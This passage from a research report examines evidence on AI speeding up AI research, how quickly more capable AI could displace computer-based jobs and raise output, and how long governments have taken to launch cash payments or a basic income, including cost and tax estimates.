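METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so the trial would tend to underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard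 to tell how long each task took.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at 4 times and later at 12 times. Some of the difference is real, since Anthropic's employees use stronger models and the models keep improving, but the questions also differ. Some people estimate the gain on the tasks they give to AI, and others estimate it for their whole job. Counting tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI inflates the figure further.

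Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a speed-up. By this definition, AI gives a fourfold speed-up if Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached that level. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses the same definition, which is why METR's result surprised people who had dismissed the fourfold claim. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

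METR (2026) had also examined the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which the company used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. These criticisms apply even more strongly to an emoji poll.

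### Choosing what to study

AI can run many more experiments without speeding up progress much if it chooses them badly. Two months after Lifland said that nobody had publicly studied AI's progress at choosing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal* (October 2026), which tests this skill directly. The AI being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that the tested AI's own coding ability could not affect the result.

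Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half as much experiment compute to do as well. On such tasks, letting Claude choose the experiments would help a company about as much as more than doubling its research chips. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, far faster than hardware. That pace is unlikely to last long, because choosing experiments better can save only the compute that people were wasting.

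METR's own tests show a clearer weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives results for public models. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling about every four months. Models' abilities on tasks that a computer can check kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand how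 they perform.

The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, the AI was given a problem and had to find an efficient way to solve it, whereas designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring. Current AI appears to be very good at searching within an existing research program and poor at starting one, although Anthropic's unreleased models may do better than the public models that METR tested.

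Lambert (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, which would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. If Lambert is right, METR could keep finding fast progress on well-specified tasks for years without that progress leading to a takeoff. The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence because it expects AI's judgment to catch up in 2027.

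### What data would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency. A company could train models with its methods from October 2025 and October 2026, using the same amount of compute, and compare the results. This would replace the first step of Cotra's decomposition with a measurement. Anthropic has already estimated its algorithmic progress and shown the estimates to METR, but it redacted them from the published assessment.

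Measuring how much of the progress comes from AI would require an experiment inside a company. Because researchers are now unwilling to work without AI, the company could give randomly chosen teams a better model or more tokens a few months before the others. Independent judges who did not know which teams had the advantage could then rate the results. Comparing whole teams would be better than comparing single tasks, because a programmer who finishes a task faster may then wait longer for chips. Researchers would also need to repeat METR's method at OpenAI and Google to find out whether the acceleration is general or is limited to one company that had a slow year in 2025.

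If the extra pace due to AI keeps compounding as in the table above, progress should be about 3.5 times as fast as the historical rate by May 2027. If it is still about 1.7 times as fast then, the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year will have failed, although AI research would remain much faster than in 2024.

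## How quickly more capable AI would change jobs and output

Even if AI became much more capable within weeks, economic output would almost certainly not double that quickly, because it depends on factories, power plants and machines that take months or years to build. Jobs done entirely on a computer could change much faster, because employers can give that work to AI without building anything. Pay could therefore fall well before most of the extra output arrived.

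### From a capable model to a lost job

Suppose an AI company trains a model that can do the whole job of an insurer's claims assessors, who work on computers. The insurer can't use the model until the developer sells it, and a developer in the middle of a takeoff might prefer to keep its best system for its own research. Price would probably be a smaller obstacle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI is typically far cheaper than people at tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, and that the cost of a given level of ability falls rapidly every year.

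The model also needs chips to run on. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $41 billion, or $41,000 per kilowatt. If each AI worker needed one kilowatt, replacing a third of the American labor force, about 57 million people, would take 57 gigawatts and $2.3 trillion. That is less than two years of the investment the paper projects for 2025–2032, so it is possible, but not within weeks. Companies also could not fix a chip shortage quickly. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), producing a large new stock of chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. But a takeoff driven by better software would reduce the number of chips each AI worker needs.

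The insurer then has to connect the model to its records, decide which claims a person should still check, and reorganize the department. It also has to settle who is responsible when the AI wrongly refuses a claim. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow diffusion or regulation can keep people in work that AI could already do. Binder expects regulation to slow AI's spread but doubts that a ban would last, because the business would move to places that allowed the AI.

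Many of these steps can overlap. The insurer might stop hiring as soon as the model looks promising, long before rebuilding the department. For work done on computers, the whole process could plausibly take from a few months to several years. But the amount that cheaper claims handling adds to output is limited, because it does not increase the number of houses repaired.

### Weak links

Suppose a surveyor spends half of each day inspecting houses and half writing reports, and every house needs one inspection and one report. If AI writes the reports instantly and for free, the surveyor can inspect twice as many houses. Output doubles, but better report writing cannot raise it further, because inspection is now the *weak link*, the task that limits the whole job.

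Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They calculate how many times larger output would become if a group of tasks became free:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of total costs that went to those tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 when they are complements. If the free tasks made up half of all costs, output would double at σ = 0.5. It would rise by about 35 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and eightfold at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1, output would have no limit. So the rule that making half the work free at most doubles output holds only if tasks are fairly strong complements.

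Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so making it free would add less than 1 percent to output at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid labor and a third of the economy. Even infinite productivity in that third would raise output by a little under 20 percent.

The formula assumes the amount of all other work stays fixed, but the surveyor gained by spending the freed time on inspections. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the model would give a gain of about 48 percent. More machines for those jobs would raise it further. The first gain could come as soon as firms adopted the AI, but the further gains would depend on retraining and investment.

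Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI automating both production and research. If machines keep improving at their historical rate across the economy, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both versions rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks people had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Neither version includes a sudden takeoff. Even in the faster one, machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, far more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion. The simulations are a better guide to a gradual transition than to what would happen if superintelligence arrived next year.

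Weak links delay benefits more than they delay harm. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. It would add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### Machines that build machines

The weak-links argument loses most of its force if AI and robots can do the physical work too. Today a country can't grow quickly just by building more factories, because it would have nobody to staff them. If factories could build robots to staff them, the country could use most of their output to build more factories and robots.

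*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, describes how AI might raise physical output. AI would at first direct human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive, that better management would make firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. That looks too high for the short run, because the extra work would need more materials, energy and machines.

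Robots would then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice what they produce in a year, so they would need about two years to reproduce it. Superhuman management might shorten this to a year or less.
- **From robots.** A robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, with the skill of a very good worker, might earn $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and replacing human engineers with cheap AI brings it back down to about one.

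The number of robots would double faster as they became cheaper to make. If the first three doublings took a year each and the doubling time then halved after every three doublings, it would fall below a week in just under six years, when there would be about 260,000 times as many robots. Davidson and Hadshar think that doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that such speeds don't break any law of nature, but they are little evidence of how long engineers would take to reach them.

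Binder studied the start of the process in more detail, using government tables of what each American industry buys from the others. A fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. But today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services and has little capacity to build machine tools, so it could not start at that pace. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition and measures the economy's size by its energy production, because every industry needs energy and its production is slow to expand.

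| Assumptions | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years more |
| Factories run day and night | 2.4 years | 1.4 years more |
| Day and night, half-year construction delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |

In this model, energy output cannot double within two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. In the first and second rows, consumption also stays at its present level, so households would be no richer when the economy had doubled.

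The calculation starts when AI and robots can already replace every worker, and it assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly. Robots are a long way from that point. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, production doubles about every three years on average. The supply of high-precision gears for robot joints limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. At that rate, making the 20 million robots that the model has by about its fourth year would take 40 years, so suppliers would have to expand greatly first.

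Binder and the weak-links economists disagree less than they seem to, because their estimates differ mainly in whether people change jobs. Suppose people still have to do one task in twenty. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, making the other nineteen free raises output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Binder argues that production could grow twentyfold, because the workers who did those nineteen tasks could all move to the remaining one. Changing jobs takes time, so the smaller estimate is more relevant to the first year or two and the larger one to later years.

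Binder also argues that slow diffusion would only delay the explosion, and calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be true for a forecast covering the whole century, but those few years matter a great deal to a government with unemployed voters.

### Why pay could fall before output rises

Replacing office workers with AI requires data centers but no new factories, and much of the computing capacity already exists. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers, who can start work with an employer's existing tools, than like cars or trains. He adds that firms and households have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

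The weak-links model also shows how pay could change. In the example where AI does all cognitive work for free, cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of machines each start with a third of income. The table tracks total pay for two values of σ, with initial output set at 100.

| Stage | Output, σ = 0.3 | Total pay | Output, σ = 0.5 | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
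| AI does the cognitive work and displaced workers have no job | 119 | 59 | 150 | 75 |
| Displaced workers move into the remaining jobs | 148 | 25 | 200 | 67 |
| The stock of machines also doubles | 238 | 119 | 300 | 150 |

At σ = 0.3, total pay falls by more than 60 percent even though output rises by almost 50 percent. Twice as many people compete for the remaining jobs while the supply of machines stays the same, so machine owners receive most of the income. Once the supply of machines also doubles, workers earn more than they did originally. At σ = 0.5, total pay never falls below its original level, although half the workforce has to change jobs to share in it. The actual fall at σ = 0.3 would probably be smaller than calculated, because employers would replace some machines with such cheap labor.

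In a 2024 paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh argued that wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation moves faster, wages can fall even while many tasks still need people. Wages can then recover and keep rising if there is always work that machines cannot do, but they collapse if AI can eventually do everything. Binder's robot figures suggest how far wages might fall. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would recover its cost in six weeks. If it lasted five years, its purchase price would come to about 70 cents an hour, and few employers would pay a person much more than that plus the robot's power and repairs for the same work.

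Manual workers might do well at first, because investors would want buildings, power lines and machinery before there were enough robots to make them. Binder thinks factory employment could plausibly rise during the boom. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure that manual wages would rise, since former office workers would be competing for the same jobs. Electricians, for example, could still be in great demand while former office workers retrained for the trade.

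### Jobs and output in late 2026

So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending on data centers. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised data center investment by 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in the stock market brings the GDP gain to about 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

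These estimates leave out any productivity gains from AI. Furman sees small signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large." *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, reaches a similar conclusion. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI spread, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

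Some economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase." On this view, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve after a new technology arrives. It first falls while firms spend time and money reorganizing, then rises as the benefits appear. Both accounts could be partly right, since AI could now be adding somewhat to a recovery that began for other reasons.

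Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on jobs as small and somewhat mixed. They find evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, as one would expect if employers were cutting hiring before laying anyone off. However, most of their analysis dates from June 2026 and so predates the models released that fall.

The latest official figures show no mass unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in the month, which is essentially no change. The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks because about as many people had jobs as a year before. The labor force shrank by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026),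 while the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million.

AI could in principle have driven some of that million out of the labor market, but November's figures don't suggest that large numbers of people are being forced out. The number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 that month, and fewer said they had given up looking because no jobs were available. One month's figures are noisy, however.

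Households may have noticed AI more in prices. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while inflation was 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less. Carollo and colleagues find that demand for data center equipment and higher software prices have raised overall inflation. Binder expects a larger version of this early in an industrial explosion, when investors would bid up the price of machinery and materials before production could catch up.

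This evidence fits the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption takes far longer than invention. But it comes from a time when AI could do parts of most jobs and almost no jobs completely. As long as a person still has to work with the AI, an employer saves only some of that person's time. An AI that could do the whole job would give employers a much stronger reason to reorganize, and the figures for 2026 cannot show how quickly they would do so.

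### The comparison with electricity

The best-known precedent for a long delay is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, a factory ran all its machines from one large central engine through a system of belts. To benefit from electric motors, owners had to redesign the building and the work. Rinehart (2026), citing the economic historian Paul David, dates the main gains to after 1914–17, when looser regulation allowed more experiments with production methods. The first public power stations had opened more than thirty years earlier.

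AI could spread faster than electric motors did, partly because most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need, so firms would not have to rebuild their workplaces. A capable AI could also do much of the redesign, whereas people had to work out for themselves how to redesign factories around electric motors. And new firms could organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that had not yet changed.

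Investors are also paying for the infrastructure sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that data center investment will average about 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on electrification or the railroads.

These advantages apply mostly to office work. Hospitals, building sites and warehouses would still need new equipment, new layouts and often official approval. Changes to physical work could therefore take decades, as they did with electrification, although AI that could also design and build the equipment would probably shorten the delay to years.

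### Likely delays at each takeoff speed

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, not the results of a model. They count from when AI can do most computer-based work as well as people can.

| Length of takeoff | Large job losses in computer-based work | First doubling of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | 6 months to 3 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Months to a few years | 1 to 5 years | 4 to 12 years |
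| Many years | 5 to 20 years | 10 to 25 years |

After a takeoff of days or weeks, firms would have made few preparations and robots would still be scarce, but the extremely capable AI could help firms adapt and build more robots. The lower limit of three years for output is the 2.4 years in Binder's most favorable case plus some time to get started. That limit would be too high if superintelligence quickly invented much faster ways to make things, such as molecular machines. The upper limit would be too low if governments restricted automation or the AI could not get enough chips and energy.

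A takeoff of a year or two leaves firms a little more time to adapt before superintelligence arrives, so some job losses would probably come during the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts many years, most of the economic change could happen before it ends. The upper limit of 25 years for output to double is roughly today's pace of world growth, which would mean that weak links had canceled most of the benefit.

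The hardest period for workers would come after employers had replaced much of their office staff but before the extra factories and machines had been built. In a very fast takeoff, that period could begin within a year and last several more years. A government that wanted to support people's incomes during that time would have to raise most of the money from an economy not much larger than today's.

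## How long governments take to introduce a basic income

The United States has sent cash to about 80 million households within three weeks of passing a law, but it has also taken more than four years to get from a law to the first monthly benefit check. Before it can make a first payment, a government has to notice the problem, legislate, find the money, and build a register of recipients and a way to pay them. A government that already has a register and can borrow money avoids much of this work.

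### Noticing lost jobs

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey about a single week, usually the one that includes the 12th. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes the result on the first Friday of the following month. Someone who loses a job just after the survey week may not affect the published rate for almost seven weeks. One month's change is often no larger than the noise in the survey, so officials would probably wait for two or three bad months before concluding that unemployment was rising.

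The count of jobs, which comes from employers, arrives on a similar schedule but is less reliable at first. The Bureau revises it twice in the next two months and once a year against employers' tax records. In September 2025, it announced that its count for March of that year was probably about 911,000 jobs too high. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits appear within days and would reveal a sudden wave of layoffs. But they don't include graduates who were never hired, and a hiring freeze is a likely first sign of job losses from AI.

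It is even harder to tell whether AI is the cause. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites 87,000 American job cuts that employers attributed directly to AI between January and May 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so these cuts are about 1 percent of the total for those five months. Employers also choose what reason to give, and some may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor.

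Governments can act before they have proof. Congress passed a stimulus law in February 2008, ten months before the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun. But a one-time stimulus is a much smaller commitment than a permanent basic income.

### Payments that took weeks

In the 2020 pandemic, governments noticed the economic harm almost immediately because they had closed much of the economy themselves. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13 and signed a relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27. The first payments, of $1,200 or more, reached bank accounts 14 days after he signed it, according to *A message from the Commissioner* (2020), a letter from the head of the IRS, the federal tax agency. The IRS had paid 130 million people by May 8, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury, IRS Deliver Economic Impact Payments to 130 Million Americans*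 (2020).

The IRS already had addresses, and often bank details, for people who had recently filed a tax return. It also drew on its experience with an earlier payment program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In 2008, its first stimulus payments had taken 75 days.

Relying on tax returns left some people out. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that people who file no return, have no bank account or are homeless had trouble getting their money on time. In May 2021, a Treasury watchdog identified potentially 10 million more eligible people. This might affect office workers who lost their jobs to AI less, since most of them would have filed a return the year before.

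Togo moved at a similar speed with far less to build on. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, lacked the necessary information. But the voter database from its February 2020 election listed the occupations and home locations of 3.6 million people, more than 90 percent of adults. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) describes how a small team built the payment platform in ten days. People applied by dialing a short code on any mobile phone and entering their voter number, and the system sent the money to a mobile account.

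Togo's cash program started less than three weeks after the country locked down its main cities, on April 7 according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) or April 8 according to Quartz. The platform crashed on the first day under 3.9 million attempted registrations, but nearly 450,000 people received money within a week. The first phase reached about 573,000 people. The program was not universal, since it covered only informal workers in areas under lockdown, and its payments were small, at about $19 a month for men and $23 for women.

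Both governments also had money available. The United States borrowed it, while Togo drew mainly on a national emergency fund and later added French aid and money from the charity GiveDirectly. Politicians agreed quickly because almost everyone could see the emergency and few people blamed its victims. Job losses from AI might spread over several years and affect some occupations much more than others, which would make agreement harder.

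Political agreement reached in an emergency can also disappear quickly. In March 2021, Congress turned an existing tax credit for children into monthly payments. The government built the payment system in four months, and the first payments arrived in July. GAO reports that they benefited about 84 percent of American children. The payments stopped in December, after six months, because Congress did not renew them.

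### Programs that took years

Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to design Social Security, the American public pension, in June 1934, and signed the act on August 14, 1935. According to *Administering Social Security* (2010), an official history, the new agency had less than 17 months to set up earnings records for an expected 22 million workers before payroll taxes began. European experts said it was impossible. A senator's filibuster left the agency without a budget, and in March 1936 its pensions bureau had five employees. The agency met the deadline by using the post office, whose mail carriers listed the employers on their routes and delivered the forms, and whose clerks typed the cards.

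Monthly benefits started much later, mainly because workers had to pay in first. The 1935 act scheduled them for January 1942, but Congress later moved the start to January 1940, according to the Social Security Administration. Ida M. Fuller received the first monthly check on January 31, 1940. A basic income would not need a record of contributions, so the 17 months are a better guide to how long the administrative work would take than the full four and a half years.

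Alaska took about five and a half years to go from creating an oil fund to paying residents a dividend from it. Voters created the fund in November 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. It received its first deposit three months later, and legislators then spent four years discussing its purpose, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*. A 1980 law promised each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, but a lawsuit blocked the payments and the US Supreme Court struck the law down. The legislature switched to equal payments, and the first $1,000 checks went out on June 14, 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

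Britain's Universal Credit shows how long it can take to replace existing benefits. The government published its plan in November 2010, passed the law in 2012 and began paying the first claimants in 2013. The last people on the six benefits it replaces are due to move to it by the end of 2026, nearly nine years late, according to the Institute for Government's *The 15-year story of Universal Credit*. The government at one point promised to finish by 2024. It then set a deadline of March 2026, but extended it to give vulnerable claimants more time (Markson, 2026, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*).

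Universal Credit depends on each household's earnings, rent and children, so the system has to recalculate payments every month. A flat payment to every adult would be far simpler. But if a basic income replaced disability or housing benefits, officials would again have to move vulnerable people to a new system without leaving them worse off.

| Program | Time to pass the law | From law to first payment |
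|---|---|---|
| US relief payments, 2020 | 2 weeks from the emergency declaration | 2 weeks |
| Social Security | 14 months from the planning committee | 4 years 5 months for monthly benefits |
| Alaska dividend | 3 to 4 years from the vote creating the fund | About 2 years |
| Universal Credit | 16 months from the government's plan | About 1 year, and almost 15 years to reach everyone |

These cases suggest the following ranges for a rich country that pays every adult. They are rough judgments that assume the government works on the financing and the payment system at the same time.

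| Step | Emergency payments | Permanent basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1–3 months | 6 months to 2 years |
| Legislating | 2–4 weeks | 1–4 years |
| Financing | Almost immediate, by borrowing | 1–2 years to introduce a new tax |
| Register and payment system, up to the first payment | 2–10 weeks | 1–2 years |
| Total | 2–7 months | 2.5–8 years |

A government could combine the two by borrowing to fund the payments at first and introducing the taxes later. It could then start within months, but continuing the payments would depend on politicians agreeing to the taxes before lenders became unwilling to lend more.

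### What $1,000 a month would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. That equals about 62 percent of 2025 federal revenue (about $5.2 trillion) or 10.5 percent of 2025 GDP (about $31 trillion).

The pandemic payments were much smaller than this basic income would be. The first round cost $269.3 billion, according to GAO, which would fund the basic income for almost exactly one month. All the direct payments of 2020 and 2021, including the monthly child payments, came to $931 billion, enough for about three and a half months.

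Borrowing the whole amount would raise the federal deficit from about $1.8 trillion to $5 trillion a year, or 16 percent of GDP. The deficit was about 15 percent of GDP in 2020, so the United States could probably borrow this much for a year. Doing so permanently would be much riskier, especially if lenders doubted that AI would make the economy grow.

The gross cost overstates how much money a basic income would redistribute. If a person earning $100,000 received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax, neither that person nor the government would be better or worse off. The government could also save money by reducing other benefits, though some people would then lose as much as they gained.

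Even at this cost, the payment would be below the federal poverty guideline for a person living alone, which is roughly $16,000 a year. It would equal about a fifth of typical full-time earnings, so a laid-off accountant with a mortgage would still be in serious financial trouble.

### Why the tax base matters

More than four fifths of federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and most of that comes from wages. If AI reduced wages, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed support.

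Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor could ever raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 50 percent of output when capital receives a third of income, 18 percent when it receives 80 percent, and 5 percent when it receives 95 percent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP, so if capital's share reached 80 percent, no tax rate on labor could pay even for today's government.

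Output would probably be much larger by then, so tax revenue from labor could still rise in dollars. The earlier weak-links example, in which AI does all cognitive work, illustrates this. Suppose the government taxes pay at 30 percent and machine owners' income at 15 percent, which together raise 25 percent of output before AI. The last column shows how many percentage points the government would have to add to the tax on owners to fund a basic income costing 10.5 percent of today's output.

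| Stage, with σ = 0.3 | Output | Total pay | Owners' income | Tax revenue | Extra tax on owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 67 | 33 | 25 | 32 points |
| Displaced workers have no job | 119 | 59 | 60 | 27 | 18 points |
| Displaced workers find other jobs | 148 | 25 | 123 | 26 | 9 points |

Revenue hardly changes in this example, even though output rises by almost half, because income moves to people who pay a lower rate. The basic income becomes much easier to afford if the government can tax owners. But the worst unemployment comes at the middle stage, when the extra tax is still twice as high as it would be later. The example also assumes that owners cannot move their profits abroad.

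Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption first, because this taxes the money that owners of capital spend but not the money they invest in new machines. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth together. They estimate that a rate of 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. By the same arithmetic, adding the $1,000 basic income would raise the rate to about 53 percent. Recipients would pay the tax too, so if shops passed on a 25 percent tax in full, $1,000 would buy only what $800 had bought before. A flat payment would still leave poorer people better off.

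Taxes on computing power or robots are a worse choice early on because they discourage companies from building the machines that would make everyone richer. Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for AI services that people buy for their own use, such as a chatbot subscription, since a tax on those is a form of consumption tax. They also favor heavy taxes on monopoly profits and other returns above what is needed to attract investment, though officials would struggle to distinguish these from rewards for taking risks.

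If AI systems eventually controlled most of the economy and reinvested nearly everything, little would reach human consumers, and taxing AI capital would become important. In a simple model, the best tax is then about 4 percent of that capital a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. A higher tax would give people more now but less later, because it would slow growth.

New taxes also take time to introduce. The United States has no national value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption, so it would have to build one from scratch. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares such a reform to the introduction of the modern income tax and the spread of value-added taxes, and notes that governments sometimes made those changes late.

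### What cash trials found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran one of the largest American trials. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. In results published in 2024, those who got $1,000 were about 2 percentage points less likely to work, and worked a little over an hour less per week. Not counting the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, or about $1 less for every $8 of cash. Their stress and food shortages fell in the first year, but these improvements had largely disappeared by the second.

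Finland's government announced a basic income trial in May 2015 and took about 20 months to start it, even though it covered only 2,000 people. The participants, chosen at random from unemployed people, received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and kept the money if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but a change to the rules for other unemployed people may have affected that result. They also reported being more satisfied with their lives, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

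The trials show that a modest payment does not make most people stop working. They reveal much less about a national program during mass job loss:

- **Jobs were available.** Recipients who wanted to work could look for jobs in an ordinary labor market. If AI had taken most office jobs, a small reduction in people's willingness to work would hardly matter.
- **Few people took part.** A few thousand recipients cannot affect rents, prices or wages. Payments to 270 million adults could affect all three.
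- **Outsiders paid.** The participants did not face the higher taxes that a national program would require.
- **The payments ended.** People may keep a job because they know the money will stop after two or three years.

Alaska's dividend avoids some of these problems because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone in the state. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2018 that the dividend had no clear effect on total employment but increased part-time work. But it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far too little to live on.

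### Proposals made because of AI

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have introduced a national basic income because of AI. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, but for reasons other than AI. The money comes from a trust fund financed by the United States.

Germany's leaders have started to discuss a basic income. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the question deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested that a basic income could cushion the disruption from AI, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026). The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create about as many new ones, so a government that believes this forecast has little reason to hurry.

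The most detailed proposal in the United States is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The companies would pay the tax in shares to a national fund, which would send money to the public as the shares gained value. The fund would also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

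President Trump has also shown interest in government stakes in AI companies and has discussed them with the industry. No details were public as of July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The same article cites a report by Congress's research service warning that companies or shareholders could challenge Sanders's compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. Alaska's experience suggests that such a lawsuit could delay payments by years.

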